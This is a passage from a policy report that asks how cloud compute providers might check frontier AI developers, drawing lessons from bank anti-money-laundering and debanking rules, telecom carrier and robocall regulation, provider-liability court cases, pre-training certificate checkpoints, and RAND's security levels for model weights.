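Banks largely ignored the reporting rules at first. According to Egan and Heim, regulators did not enforce them for more than a decade, until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reporting. Customers also evaded the rules by splitting large cash deposits to stay under the $10,000 reporting threshold. Compute providers would probably neglect customer checks too if they expected no penalty for missing them.

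Larger fines can create the opposite problem, as the economist Előd Takáts showed in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011). In the model, a bank judges how suspicious each transaction is and reports those above some threshold to a government that can investigate only some of them. If the bank fails to report a transaction that turns out to be laundering, it pays a fine.

If there is no fine, the bank has no reason to spend money on watching transactions. A moderate fine leads it to watch them and report the worst cases. As the fine rises, the bank protects itself by also reporting transactions that it thinks are probably innocent, which makes it harder for the government to tell which reports the bank takes seriously. In the extreme case, the bank reports everything, and its reports are as useless to the government as no reports. Takáts proposed lower fines and a fee for each report to discourage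 banks from filing needless ones.

Sometimes the rules require banks to file reports even when nothing looks suspicious. Many US states allow the sale of cannabis, but federal law has long prohibited it, so banks routinely file reports on cannabis businesses. About 80% of these reports record only that the customer is in the cannabis trade, according to The Marijuana Herald's *FinCEN Releases Latest Cannabis Banking Data, Raising Questions Over Reporting Rules* (2025).

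TD Bank shows what can happen when a bank neglects this duty. In October 2024, it pleaded guilty to conspiracy charges that included money laundering, and agreed to pay US authorities about $3.1 billion in total. According to the Justice Department, the bank's software left 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, unmonitored between January 2018 and April 2024. Three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts. One of them moved more than $470 million of that and gave bank employees over $57,000 in gift cards.

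TD's executives had held the compliance budget flat while the bank grew. The penalty included $1.3 billion for FinCEN, nearly all the civil fines the bureau imposed in fiscal 2025. A separate order capped the size of TD's US retail banks, so they could not make up for the fine by growing.

TD failed for years to look at most of its transactions, whereas the failure Takáts had in mind was misjudging borderline ones. A regulator can punish TD's kind of neglect heavily and still be lenient when a bank that monitors properly misses something. That leniency would give banks less reason to file reports merely to protect themselves.

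In April 2026, FinCEN proposed a rule under which a bank with a properly established anti-money-laundering programme would face enforcement only for a significant or systemic failure to maintain it, according to McDermott's *FinCEN proposes fundamental reform of AML/CFT program*. JD Supra's *FinCEN's Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* (2026) says FinCEN accepts that no institution can catch every illicit transaction. The rule was still a proposal on 10 September 2026, when American Banker's *FinCEN's AML overhaul* (2026) described what banks should do before it is final.

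A rule for compute providers could make the same distinction. The regulator would penalise a provider that had no working system for spotting large training runs, but not one whose system missed a carefully disguised run. This distinction matters more if the provider has to refuse customers as well as report them. A bank loses little by reporting a customer unnecessarily, because it usually keeps the customer, but a cloud company that refuses a customer unnecessarily loses the sale. It will therefore be most willing to refuse customers who bring in little money.

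### De-risking

Banks have already dropped or restricted whole classes of customers without assessing them one by one, a practice regulators call *de-risking*. In its *De-risking Strategy* (2023), the US Treasury listed small money-transfer firms, charities working abroad and foreign banks with little US business among those most affected, and found that profit was the main reason. If careful checks on a small charity cost more than the bank earns from its account, the bank saves money by closing the account. It also avoids any blame if the charity's money reaches a terrorist group.

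A cloud company can justify a team of compliance officers for a frontier developer that spends hundreds of millions of dollars, but perhaps not for a university laboratory or a small foreign start-up. Researchers who train models to deceive so that they can study the behaviour might be especially likely to be turned away, because their work would look alarming in a provider's records and bring in little revenue. A high compute threshold would protect most of these customers, unless cloud companies added their own safety margin and turned people away well below it.

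### The dispute over debanking

Critics use *debanking* to mean account closures they regard as political. President Trump's Executive Order 14331, of August 2025, defines it as restricting a customer's access to banking because of political or religious beliefs, or because of lawful business activities that the bank disfavours for political reasons. The order required banking regulators to look for such practices.

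The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, announced its first measures that September. It said banks should base decisions about access on "individualized, objective, and risk-based analyses". Reg Report's *Bulletins aim to ‘end weaponization of financial system’* (2025) describes an accompanying reminder about the proper use of suspicious activity reports and the limits on releasing customers' records. According to preliminary findings published in December (OCC, 2025), the OCC was also looking for cases in which banks had helped federal police monitor people through transactions associated with particular political views.

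In April 2026, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, another bank regulator, issued a rule that bars their examiners from penalising a bank over "reputation risk". The term covers damage to a bank's public image for reasons not clearly related to its finances or operations. Mondaq's *FDIC And OCC Issue Final Rule Prohibiting Use Of Reputation Risk* (2026) explains that the regulators had never clearly said which customers posed such a risk, so supervision sometimes depended on the personal views of their staff. The rule, which took effect in June, limits the regulators but does not require banks to accept any particular customer.

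The OCC's final report on debanking, published in October 2026, covered the nine largest national banks. Its staff reviewed nearly 100,000 complaints, hundreds of individual decisions and about 420,000 pages of documents. They found vague policies on reputation risk, as well as special restrictions on industries such as coal, firearms, tobacco and digital assets. According to National Law Review's *OCC Final Report on Debanking Focuses on Subjective Risk Practices* (2026), the OCC believes these policies may have hurt smaller businesses most, while exceptions preserved lucrative relationships.

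People still disagree about how much of this was political. CBS News' *Top U.S. banks dropped customers over political and religious views, regulator says* reported that WePay, a payments firm owned by JPMorgan Chase, had closed the accounts of several merchants who sold Trump-related goods. JPMorgan said that WePay had failed to meet its standards and no longer operated. The OCC also found that some banks had turned away Democratic-leaning organisations. Compliance Week's *Banking experts see Trump’s fingerprints on OCC’s ‘debanking’ report* (2026) reported that some banking experts saw political motives behind the OCC's report.

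The OCC did not claim that the banks had necessarily broken the law, as Legal 500's *OCC Releases Report On Large Bank “Debanking Activities”* (2026) points out. The agency said it was considering further rules against political and religious discrimination, and guidance on how banks should apply the Bank Secrecy Act to certain customers. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has also begun to act against debanking, according to Compliance Week's *CFPB targets debanking practices after OCC report* (2026).

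The secrecy of suspicious activity reports makes these disputes harder to settle. A bank that closes an account after filing one cannot tell the customer about the report, so a closure based on signs of fraud may look the same to outsiders as one based on politics. Banks are also in a difficult position when governments change. Mondaq's *OCC Releases Preliminary Findings From Debanking Investigation* describes them as caught between obeying today's rules and being punished for it later by the same regulators.

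Cloud companies could be in the same position. One administration might criticise a provider for serving a developer it considers reckless, and the next might investigate the provider for dropping a lawful business. If the provider published its standard and gave a written reason for each refusal, it would have some protection and the developer would have something specific to challenge. The US Constitution also limits how far officials may press a company to drop a customer.

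Customer checks can also take on new purposes. FinCEN's November 2026 proposal on beneficial owners would expressly allow, but not require, banks to ask about immigration status and permission to work. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions To Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) advises banks to be cautious, because Congress, state authorities or a future administration may question why they asked. Unless the law restricted its use, a government register of who trains large AI models would likewise interest agencies that have nothing to do with AI safety.

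### Few customers, but an unclear offence

Compute providers would have one large advantage over banks, which is that few companies could order a frontier training run. Banks screen millions of people for an offence that few of them commit, so even an accurate test flags many innocent customers.

Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose one customer in 10,000 at a large bank launders money, and the bank's test flags 90% of launderers and 1% of everyone else. Then suppose a regulator screens 50 frontier-scale customers a year, five of whom have broken a safety rule. In the last row of the table, the 50 customers are the same, but the rule is so vague that the test flags 20% of the innocent ones.

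| Case | Customers | Offenders | Offenders flagged | Innocent customers flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 10,000,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 99,990 | 0.9% |
| Compute, clear rule | 50 | 5 | 4.5 | 0.45 | 91% |
| Compute, vague rule | 50 | 5 | 4.5 | 9 | 33% |

The high share of correct flags in the second row comes from the assumption that one frontier customer in ten breaks the rule. If offenders were as rare among developers as among bank customers, nearly every flag would be wrong. But with only 50 customers, there would be about one false alarm every two years, which a regulator could investigate thoroughly. An agency with competent staff could handle even the nine false alarms a year under a vague rule.

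Each mistake would cost much more, however. A bank employee can often dismiss an alert after a short review, while pausing a training run may leave thousands of expensive chips idle. With five offenders a year, providers would also need a long time to learn whether a test caught 90% of them or only 60%.

Banks also have a clearer idea of what they are looking for. US law ties money laundering to the proceeds of listed crimes, and courts have decided thousands of cases. A bank may not know where a customer's money came from, but prosecutors can later try to prove that it came from selling drugs, and investigators can study how the customer moved it. Nothing comparable exists for an unsafe training run. Experts disagree about which capabilities are dangerous, how to test for them and what precautions are enough, and a model may cause no harm until long after training.

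The warning signs suggested so far do not answer this question. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, gives the example of a developer that seems to use much more compute than its stated project needs. This suggests that the developer's statement was wrong, but the project may still be harmless. A dangerous project that used the expected amount of compute would not be flagged. Takáts's model suggests that providers would report almost every large run if a regulator told them to report "unsafe" runs without defining the word, and fined them for the ones they missed. The OCC's objection to reputation risk, that nobody had stated the criteria, would also apply to the providers' judgements.

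A law could give providers a clearer task by defining the offence as something they can check, such as starting a run above a compute threshold without notifying the regulator or without a valid compliance attestation. Providers would then raise few false alarms, and developers would know in advance what they had to do. But providers would not flag a dangerous model if its developer had met these requirements.

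## What do telephone and internet carriers' duties teach?

US telephone companies, unlike banks, mostly can't choose their customers. They are *common carriers*, businesses that must serve anyone who makes a reasonable request, at reasonable rates and without unreasonable discrimination. Railways and ferries have long had similar duties. The Communications Act of 1934 sets out the duties of telephone companies, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) enforces them.

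### The duty to serve every customer

A carrier free to pick its customers could favour its own subsidiary or cut off a critic, who might have no other way to make a call. If cloud companies had a carrier's duty to serve all customers, they couldn't refuse a developer merely because they thought it reckless.

Cloud companies are not common carriers under current US law when they rent out AI chips. The Communications Act of 1934, as amended, imposes a duty to serve on companies that transmit a customer's information unchanged between points the customer chooses. Services that store or process information, such as by training a model, are *information services* and have no such duty. In January 2025, a federal appeals court held that even home internet access is an information service. Courts also consider whether a company offers to serve everyone alike, and cloud companies negotiate contracts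 for the largest clusters individually.

A cloud company may therefore turn a developer away unless a contract or another law, such as antitrust law, prevents it. The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman have proposed requiring cloud companies to serve AI developers without discrimination, so that a company with its own models can't withhold compute from its rivals. Such a duty would bar a provider from refusing a developer based on its private opinion of them, but it could still allow a safety condition that applied equally to every developer.

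Even common carriers must sometimes refuse service. Under the Wire Act of 1961, a telephone company must cut off a line if a law enforcement agency notifies it in writing that the customer is using the line for illegal gambling. The company doesn't have to decide whether the customer is gambling, but it must give the customer reasonable notice before cutting off the line. It is immune from liability for complying with the agency's notification, and the customer can ask a court to restore the line.

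A compute law could work the same way. The safety regulator would notify the provider that a developer had broken a rule, the provider would stop the training run, and the developer could challenge the decision in court. The provider would need no expertise in AI safety, but it would not give the regulator any new information.

### Building access into the network

Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) in 1994 because new telephone technology was making wiretaps harder. The act requires carriers to design their networks to allow wiretaps. A carrier must be able to isolate one customer's communications, pick out information such as the numbers dialled, and deliver both to the government when a court order or other legal authority permits it.

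CALEA also limits this access. One of the carrier's employees must take part in activating a tap on its premises, and the carrier must protect the privacy of everyone else's calls. The police can't dictate how the carrier designs its equipment, and the carrier doesn't have to decrypt messages that customers encrypted themselves.

Congress authorised $500 million to pay for changes to equipment that carriers had installed by the start of 1995. Carriers generally pay for newer equipment themselves. If the FCC finds that compliance isn't reasonably achievable, the government must either pay the extra cost or treat the carrier as compliant.

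CALEA exempts information services, so it at first left out much of the internet. In 2005, the FCC extended it to broadband companies with their own networks and to internet telephone services that connect to the ordinary phone system. The FCC relied on a clause about services that replace a substantial part of local telephone service, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision in 2006. Renting AI chips doesn't replace telephone service, so the FCC could not use this clause to cover AI training, and Congress would need to pass a new law.

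The shutdown capability in California's vetoed Senate Bill 1047 would have been a similar built-in control over compute.

Built-in access can also help intruders. In 2024, US officials disclosed that hackers backed by the Chinese state, known as Salt Typhoon, had broken into several American telecommunications companies. Officials quoted in a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2025) said the intrusion allowed China to locate millions of people and record phone calls. The FBI and the US cybersecurity agency said in November 2024 that the hackers had also copied some information that law enforcement had requested under court orders. This shows that the hackers reached sensitive material connected with surveillance, though it doesn't prove that they got in through the wiretap systems.

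In January 2025, the FCC ruled that CALEA requires carriers to secure their networks against unlawful access and interception, according to an FCC summary. That November it voted 2–1 to rescind the ruling. The new majority considered the ruling a misreading of the Act and thought the cybersecurity rules proposed alongside it would be ineffective (FCC, 2025). In USTelecom's *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on CALEA* (2025), carriers' trade associations welcomed the vote and said carriers needed flexibility to respond to new threats.

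If a government made compute providers build tools for inspecting or stopping training runs, it would need to set security requirements for those tools at the same time. A spy who took over an inspection tool might learn a developer's methods or steal its model weights, and a saboteur could use a shutdown tool to halt the developer's work. A provider that kept only records of chip-hours would have much less worth stealing.

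### Refusing calls from unlisted companies

The US system against illegal *robocalls* (automated or prerecorded calls) is the closest working model for access that depends on an attestation. A call may pass through several companies before it reaches the recipient, so the FCC makes each company responsible for checking the one that hands it the call.

Fraudsters often fake the number that appears on the recipient's screen. Under a caller-ID system called STIR/SHAKEN, the company that puts a call onto the network attaches a digital signature. The recipient's phone company verifies the signature and can use it when deciding whether to block the call. The signing company also chooses one of three attestation levels:

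| Level | What the signing company asserts |
|---|---|
| A | It knows the customer, and the customer has the right to use the number |
| B | It knows the customer, but can't confirm the right to use the number |
| C | It knows only where it received the call, for example from a foreign company |

All three levels concern the caller's identity and number, not what the caller says, so a fraudster who rents a number openly can correctly receive an A.

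The Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority (STI-GA), an industry body, sets the conditions for the certificates that companies need to sign calls. STI-GA (2026) reports that FCC orders led many companies to lose or gain authorisation in 2025.

Telephone companies must also file in the FCC's Robocall Mitigation Database, which opened in 2021 and now holds more than 11,000 filings. According to the FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026), each company must identify itself and its owners or managers, state whether it uses STIR/SHAKEN, and explain how it keeps illegal robocalls off its network. It must also promise to respond within 24 hours to requests to trace suspicious calls. A company officer signs the filing under penalty of perjury.

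A phone company may accept calls directly from another company only if that company's filing is in the database. If the FCC removes the filing, other phone companies must stop taking the company's calls, except emergency calls, which in effect disconnects it from the US phone network. In Kraakman's terms, the companies refusing the calls act as bouncers, because they only have to check a list. The FCC bases these rules partly on the same provisions that require common carriers to behave reasonably. A carrier with a general duty to serve anyone who asks can therefore also be required to refuse those who fail a public test.

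A separate rule requires more judgement. Each company must take reasonable steps to make sure the companies sending it calls aren't using it to carry large amounts of illegal traffic. In a May 2026 proposal, the FCC concluded that some companies skip even basic checks because new business brings in revenue. It cited a complaint from the National Consumer Law Center about a company called SK Teleco. Investigators had repeatedly told other carriers that they had traced scam calls to SK Teleco, but the carriers kept accepting its calls.

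### What did the filings prove?

Many filings showed only that someone had submitted a form. According to the FCC, companies had uploaded technical background, unrelated documents and, in one case, a tax document instead of their plan for stopping robocalls. One company used the personal details of someone who had no connection with it. The FCC also suspects that fraudsters keep dummy filings ready so that if it removes a company, the company can quickly resume business under another name.

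Companies said in 6,689 filings that they had fully or partly adopted STIR/SHAKEN, but only 2,143 companies were on the official list of those authorised to sign calls. Related companies may file separately while sharing an authorisation, so the difference doesn't show that more than 4,500 filings were false. The FCC asked whether companies were sharing authorisations and whether the rules allowed it, but it could have found the discrepancy automatically by comparing the filings with the list.

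The FCC has removed many companies since August 2025:

| Date | Companies removed | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 6 August 2025 | 185 | Missing information |
| 25 August 2025 | 1,203 | Missing information |
| Later in 2025 | 12 | Unanswered requests to trace calls |
| March 2026 | 1 (Belthrough) | No response to a notice about suspected illegal calls |
| June 2026 | 1 (SK Teleco) | No response to an order about 16 inadequately answered trace requests |
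| 2 September 2026 | 14 | Breaches of the robocall rules |

From the start of 2025 to July 2026, the FCC removed just over 1,400 deficient filings. The two large batches of August 2025 account for 1,388 of them, so the FCC removed nearly all these companies for incomplete paperwork. Some may also have carried illegal calls, but the FCC didn't have to show that they had.

The FCC was also slow to act. The 185 companies had missed a deadline in February 2024, according to Telecommunications Law Professionals' *FCC’s Enforcement Bureau Releases Order Removing 185 Companies from RMD* (2025). The FCC named more than 2,400 companies with deficient filings that December and took another eight months to remove these 185. A training run could finish long before a regulator working at that pace withdrew a developer's certificate. Once the FCC acts, disconnection is quick. The FCC (2026) gave other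 carriers two days to start blocking the 14 companies it removed in September 2026.

The filings were more useful as promises than as evidence. Belthrough had certified that it would help the FCC investigate illegal robocalls, then ignored the agency. According to Telecommunications Law Professionals' *FCC Releases Final Determination and Removal Robocalling Order for Belthrough* (2026), this contradicted the certification and gave the FCC grounds for removal. The FCC treated the breach as wilful, which allowed it to skip one of the usual warnings. An AI regulator could use a developer's signed promise to admit inspectors in the same way, even if the promise gave the compute provider no information about the model.

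Removed companies can return under new names. The FCC found that One Owl Telecom had the same staff, internet addresses and customers as two companies it had already ordered to stop carrying illegal calls. In July 2026, the FCC proposed checking filings before they appear in the database, and asked whether it should bar the people behind removed companies and require audits or bank guarantees. A frontier developer would find it harder to disguise itself, because it needs hundreds of millions of dollars and a specialised workforce. But a newly formed company could order compute for the developer, and a provider that checked only for a valid certificate might not notice the connection.

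Disconnecting a telephone company also cuts off its lawful customers, so the FCC proposed making the company warn them and asked how long they would need to find another supplier. Businesses that depend on a developer's model would need similar protection if a cloud company stopped running it.

### Did illegal calls fall?

Complaints about robocalls fell, but the available figures end in 2024, so they can't show whether the mass removals of 2025 helped. In Compliance Magazine's *FCC Releases Annual Robocall Report* describes the 906,622 complaints the FCC received between 2020 and 2024 as a significant decrease. People may be complaining less because they have stopped answering unknown numbers or no longer expect a complaint to achieve anything.

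The number of calls appears to have changed less. YouMail, a call-blocking company, estimated that there were about 58.5 billion US robocalls in 2019 and 52.8 billion in 2024. Its totals include lawful calls such as appointment reminders, so they don't show how many illegal calls people received.

TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025* found that only 44.4% of calls were still signed when they reached the recipient's phone company. TransNexus, which sells call-authentication software, thinks much of the problem is that signatures are lost when calls cross older parts of the network.

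A high attestation level is also weak evidence that a call is honest. The ten companies that TransNexus identified as generating the most robocalls had signed 89.4% of their calls at level A, according to a comment cited by the FCC. Some of these attestations may have been false, but a company can also truthfully confirm that a scammer has the right to use a number. Likewise, an AI developer could have a genuine certificate for completing a safety test that failed to detect the danger.

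Another company told the FCC that 25 carriers handled 80% of the illegal calls it had analysed. If that is typical, removing more than a thousand companies for missing paperwork may have done little to reduce illegal calls. The FCC might achieve more by investigating those 25 carriers closely.

### When is a provider liable for its customers' conduct?

The robocall rules give telephone companies duties of their own. Without such duties, a company that knowingly serves a wrongdoer may not be liable, as two recent Supreme Court decisions show.

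*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) concerned an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub that killed 39 people. Relatives of one victim sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a law that allows claims against anyone who aids and abets certain terrorist acts by knowingly giving substantial assistance. They argued that the companies knew the group was using their services and had done too little to stop it.

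The Court unanimously rejected the claim. It held that aiding and abetting requires conscious and culpable participation in the wrongdoing, whereas the companies had dealt with the group at arm's length, as they did with billions of other users. The relatives had identified no duty requiring the companies to cut off customers they knew were acting illegally, though the Court accepted that such a duty might exist in some circumstances. It also did not rule out liability for a company that provides routine services in an unusual way or sells unusually dangerous goods.

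The company in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026) had more specific warnings. Cox, an internet provider, had received more than 163,000 notices of copyright infringement by its subscribers, according to TAGAlliances' *Muddied Harbors* (2026). Over the period at issue, it cut off 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for nonpayment. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

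The Supreme Court ruled for Cox on 25 March 2026. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for seven justices that a provider is liable for contributing to a customer's infringement only if it intended people to use its service to infringe. According to Jones Day's *ISPs Off the Hook* (2026), the copyright owner must show that the provider actively encouraged infringement or offered a service tailored to it. A provider isn't liable merely for continuing to serve a customer it knows is infringing.

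Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority's test was too narrow. She would have kept other forms of secondary liability, according to AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026).

Neither decision directly governs AI safety, since one interpreted an anti-terrorism law and the other concerned copyright. But a court that followed their reasoning would probably not hold a cloud company liable just for continuing to rent chips to a developer that it knew had skipped a required safety test. AI chips have many lawful uses, so it would be hard to argue that the service was tailored to breaking the rule. The court might rule differently if the cloud company had helped the developer split a large training run among several accounts to hide it from the regulator.

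A frontier developer's relationship with its cloud company is also closer than the relationships in these cases. Engineers from the two companies may plan a cluster together for months, so the provider is less like a bystander than Twitter was. Under the majority's test in *Cox*, however, even detailed knowledge would not make the provider liable unless it intended to help break the rule.

A legislature could avoid this problem by making it an offence for a provider to serve a developer without a valid certificate, or to keep serving one after an official order to stop. The provider would then be liable for breaking its own duty. A law that only protected providers from lawsuits if they dropped offenders would have less effect. US copyright law already offers internet providers such protection if they have a policy of cutting off repeat infringers, but after *Cox* they face less liability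 and so have less reason to seek it.

The law would also have to say how much a provider must know before it can be penalised. In 2023, the FCC declined to penalise telephone companies for carrying calls they "knew or should have known" were illegal, because it thought the standard unrealistic and likely to disrupt the market. In July 2026, it asked whether to reconsider. The standard would be more realistic for a cloud company with a handful of frontier customers than for a carrier that handles millions of calls a day, provided the safety rule was clear enough for the company to recognise a breach.

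## What could a provider require before a large training run?

A law that required a certificate for access to compute would have to specify what the certificate covers and when the provider must ask for it. Different evidence exists at different stages of building a model. Together, existing proposals suggest four points at which a provider could demand documents.

| Stage | Document | Who signs it | What it proves | If it is missing |
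|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing the contract | Published safety framework and a promise to supply the later documents | A senior officer of the developer | The developer has a policy and has accepted the conditions | The provider doesn't sign, or caps the customer's compute |
| Reserving a large cluster | Receipt for a notice to the regulator, risk assessment for the run, and security audit | The regulator, the developer and an outside assessor respectively | The regulator knows about the run, the developer has a plan, and security met a standard on the audit date | The provider doesn't hand over the cluster |
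| Set points during training | Test results for a saved copy of the model | The developer or an outside evaluator | That copy went through the stated tests | The provider allows a short grace period, then pauses the run |
| Before the finished model is served | Final evaluation report, and the regulator's approval if the law requires it | An outside evaluator or the regulator | The finished model went through the required tests | The provider supplies no capacity for running it |

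At signing, the provider mainly needs the developer to agree to the later checks. A provider that has already promised capacity can't easily add conditions, so the contract should list each document the developer must provide and the consequences of not providing it.

The provider is in the strongest position when the developer reserves a cluster. Refusing the reservation delays a project, whereas pausing a run leaves expensive chips idle. At an invented price of $2 per chip per hour, pausing a 100,000-chip cluster for one day wastes $4.8 million. The proof of notification or approval that Heim and colleagues suggest would therefore be due at reservation.

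*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes a risk assessment that a developer might submit before the run, covering the expected capabilities and risks, the security arrangements and the plans for testing. The paper treats this as a small extra burden because companies already run internal checks before such an expensive project. Waiting for a regulator's approval could be a much larger burden if the developer had already booked the chips.

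During training, the provider could schedule checks by the amount of compute used, which it can estimate from chip-hours. In a run of 10^27 operations at a steady speed over 100 days, checks at 10^26, 3 × 10^26 and 9 × 10^26 operations would fall on days 10, 30 and 90. The developer would save a copy of the model each time and test it while training continued, so only a missing or alarming result would halt the run. A good result would be weak evidence that the finished model is safe. Developers usually train a model further at the end to make it better at following instructions and using tools, so an early copy may seem less capable than the finished model.

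If the last check applied only to public release, it could miss a model that the developer never releases. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, expect that once models can automate AI research, developers will gain more from using them internally than from selling access. To cover such a model, the provider would have to require the final report before any large-scale use, including use by the developer's own staff.

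### What can a developer show before the model exists?

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, but nobody can run them before the model exists. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, governments use compute thresholds as a rough substitute for measuring capabilities because they often learn what a system can do only after training or even release.

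Before a run, a provider can ask only for the developer's plans and the results for its earlier models. Suppose the last model gave a novice no useful help with a biological weapon, and the next run will use ten times as much compute. The old result would be weak evidence about the new model. A result showing that the last model was close to dangerous would be more useful, because it would give the provider a reason to demand stronger precautions from the start.

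Plans are more useful if they contain conditions that someone can check. A developer could promise to stop training if a saved copy of the model reaches a stated capability, and to resume only when the developer's security reaches a stated level. The provider could then ask whether the stronger security is ready. It may not be, since some requirements, such as special buildings and hardware, take years to arrange. Thiergart and colleagues put these requirements first, and want developers to prepare early enough to switch to the highest level of security within six months of deciding to.

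Security is therefore better suited than capability to a check before training, because the developer and the provider can build the defences, and an outsider can inspect them, before the model exists.

### Safety frameworks and government filings

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and address catastrophic risks and how they protect unreleased model weights. A provider could confirm in a few minutes that a developer has published its framework. But the developer chooses its own risk thresholds, and the provider wouldn't know whether they were sensible. A developer that broke its own strict limit would fail a compliance check that a rival with a lax limit would pass.

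SB 53 also requires a report on each new frontier model, but only when the developer deploys it. A provider could use that report only at the last of the four checks, because it would not exist before then. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish a framework and report serious incidents. Proof of compliance with either law would show that the developer has general policies, but not that anyone has reviewed the next training run.

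EU law comes closer to providing a document that a provider could request when a developer reserves compute. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations. Developers reserve compute in advance, so they will often know this before training starts. The provider could then ask for the Commission's acknowledgement of the notice. The duty covers only models for the EU market, and the United States has had no equivalent since Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI.

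The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter promise to write a safety framework and to give the Commission a report on each model before putting it on the market. The Act's duties have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to fine developers that break them. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined. A provider that required a signature would turn away any company that hadn't signed, even though it might be complying with the Act by other means.

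Illinois requires safety audits under SB 315, so a provider could learn more from an audit report than from a developer's own filing. How much more would depend on whether the auditor judged the precautions themselves or only checked whether the developer had followed its own policy.

A provider that relied on these filings would also have trouble with new companies. SB 53 requires only frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework, so a start-up with several billion dollars from investors and no product could order a very large run without having to publish one. The provider would have to ask for an equivalent document under its contract and decide itself whether the document was good enough.

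### Security levels for model weights

A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without paying for its training and without the developer's safeguards. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, draws on interviews with about 30 experts and lists 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff. It defines five security levels according to the attackers each should stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

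| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Access controls, multifactor authentication and a cloud company's usual physical security |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or opportunistic effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres and outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders such as disgruntled employees | Dedicated devices for weights, restricted software for using them, and two independent layers of security |
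| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading state-backed hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, *confidential computing* (which hides data from the machine's owner during processing), and four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, and eight independent layers |

RAND is less confident about stopping stronger attackers. It says an SL3 system can "likely" stop the attackers it is meant for, but an SL5 system could only "plausibly be claimed" to do the same. The experts largely agreed on the first two levels and disagreed sharply about the last two. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

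A provider that demanded SL5 today would probably stop all frontier training. RAND judged in 2024 that the level was impossible to reach at the time, and Thiergart and colleagues aim to reach it in 2028 or 2029. Their preliminary draft standard requires a network with no outside connections and a physical limit on how fast data can leave the rooms that hold the weights. A developer would have to move large amounts of data between such rooms on encrypted drives, and Thiergart and colleagues accept that this could make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. Current AI chips also fall short of the standard, so vendors would have to change their designs.

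SL3 is more realistic. It is meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that some developers have committed to protecting weights against these attackers, while others have made no public security commitments. The report found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. That is only mildly reassuring, because RAND's experts said most of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

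No official body issues SL3 certificates, however. RAND describes its levels as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and warns that experts may disagree about whether a real system meets one. But the levels do draw on existing standards. SL3 calls for the measures in a US government standard for protecting sensitive data, or their equivalent. SL4 calls for compliance with *FedRAMP High*, the government's strictest baseline for cloud services that hold its unclassified data. A provider could ask for evidence that a company meets both standards, but a company could meet FedRAMP High and still lack most of the measures in SL4.

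The provider would also have to supply part of the evidence. Heim and colleagues explain that the cloud company usually secures the building, the hardware and the network, while the customer looks after its own staff, data and access rules. In 2024, they thought the big providers' defences, combined with adequate spending by the customer, could stop opportunistic attackers but not well-resourced experts. A provider that refused developers for poor security might therefore be partly responsible for the weakness. An outside assessor would need to examine both companies, because a weakness at either one could let an attacker in.

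Even perfectly protected weights wouldn't keep a developer's methods secret. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the same approach to the know-how behind a model and lists 44 ways to steal that know-how. A person can pass on some of it in a short conversation, which no rule about data centres will prevent.

### The security conditions in the AI Diffusion Rule

The US government has already written detailed security conditions for access to compute. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, restricted exports of advanced AI chips to most of the world. A data-centre operator could apply to become a *validated end user*, an approved buyer that doesn't need a separate licence for each shipment. The purpose was national security, so BIS asked about theft, smuggling and foreign influence:

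- *Buildings.* Server rooms could have no windows. Each site needed guards on patrol day and night, or an intrusion alarm with a response within 15 minutes.
- *Computers.* Data centres had to meet security requirements consistent with FedRAMP High, along with nine additional controls.
- *Weights.* The weights of the most advanced closed models had to stay on devices that no other organisation used. Operators had to limit how fast data could leave through any connection to the weights.
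- *Staff.* Operators had to vet everyone with access. They could not give unescorted access to people who had worked for the government or armed forces of certain countries, including China.
- *Chips.* Operators had to account for their chips twice a year and report any theft or loss in transit within 30 days.
- *Customers.* Without permission from BIS, operators could not train the most advanced closed models outside the United States and a list of close allies, or rent out capacity for such training to companies based elsewhere.

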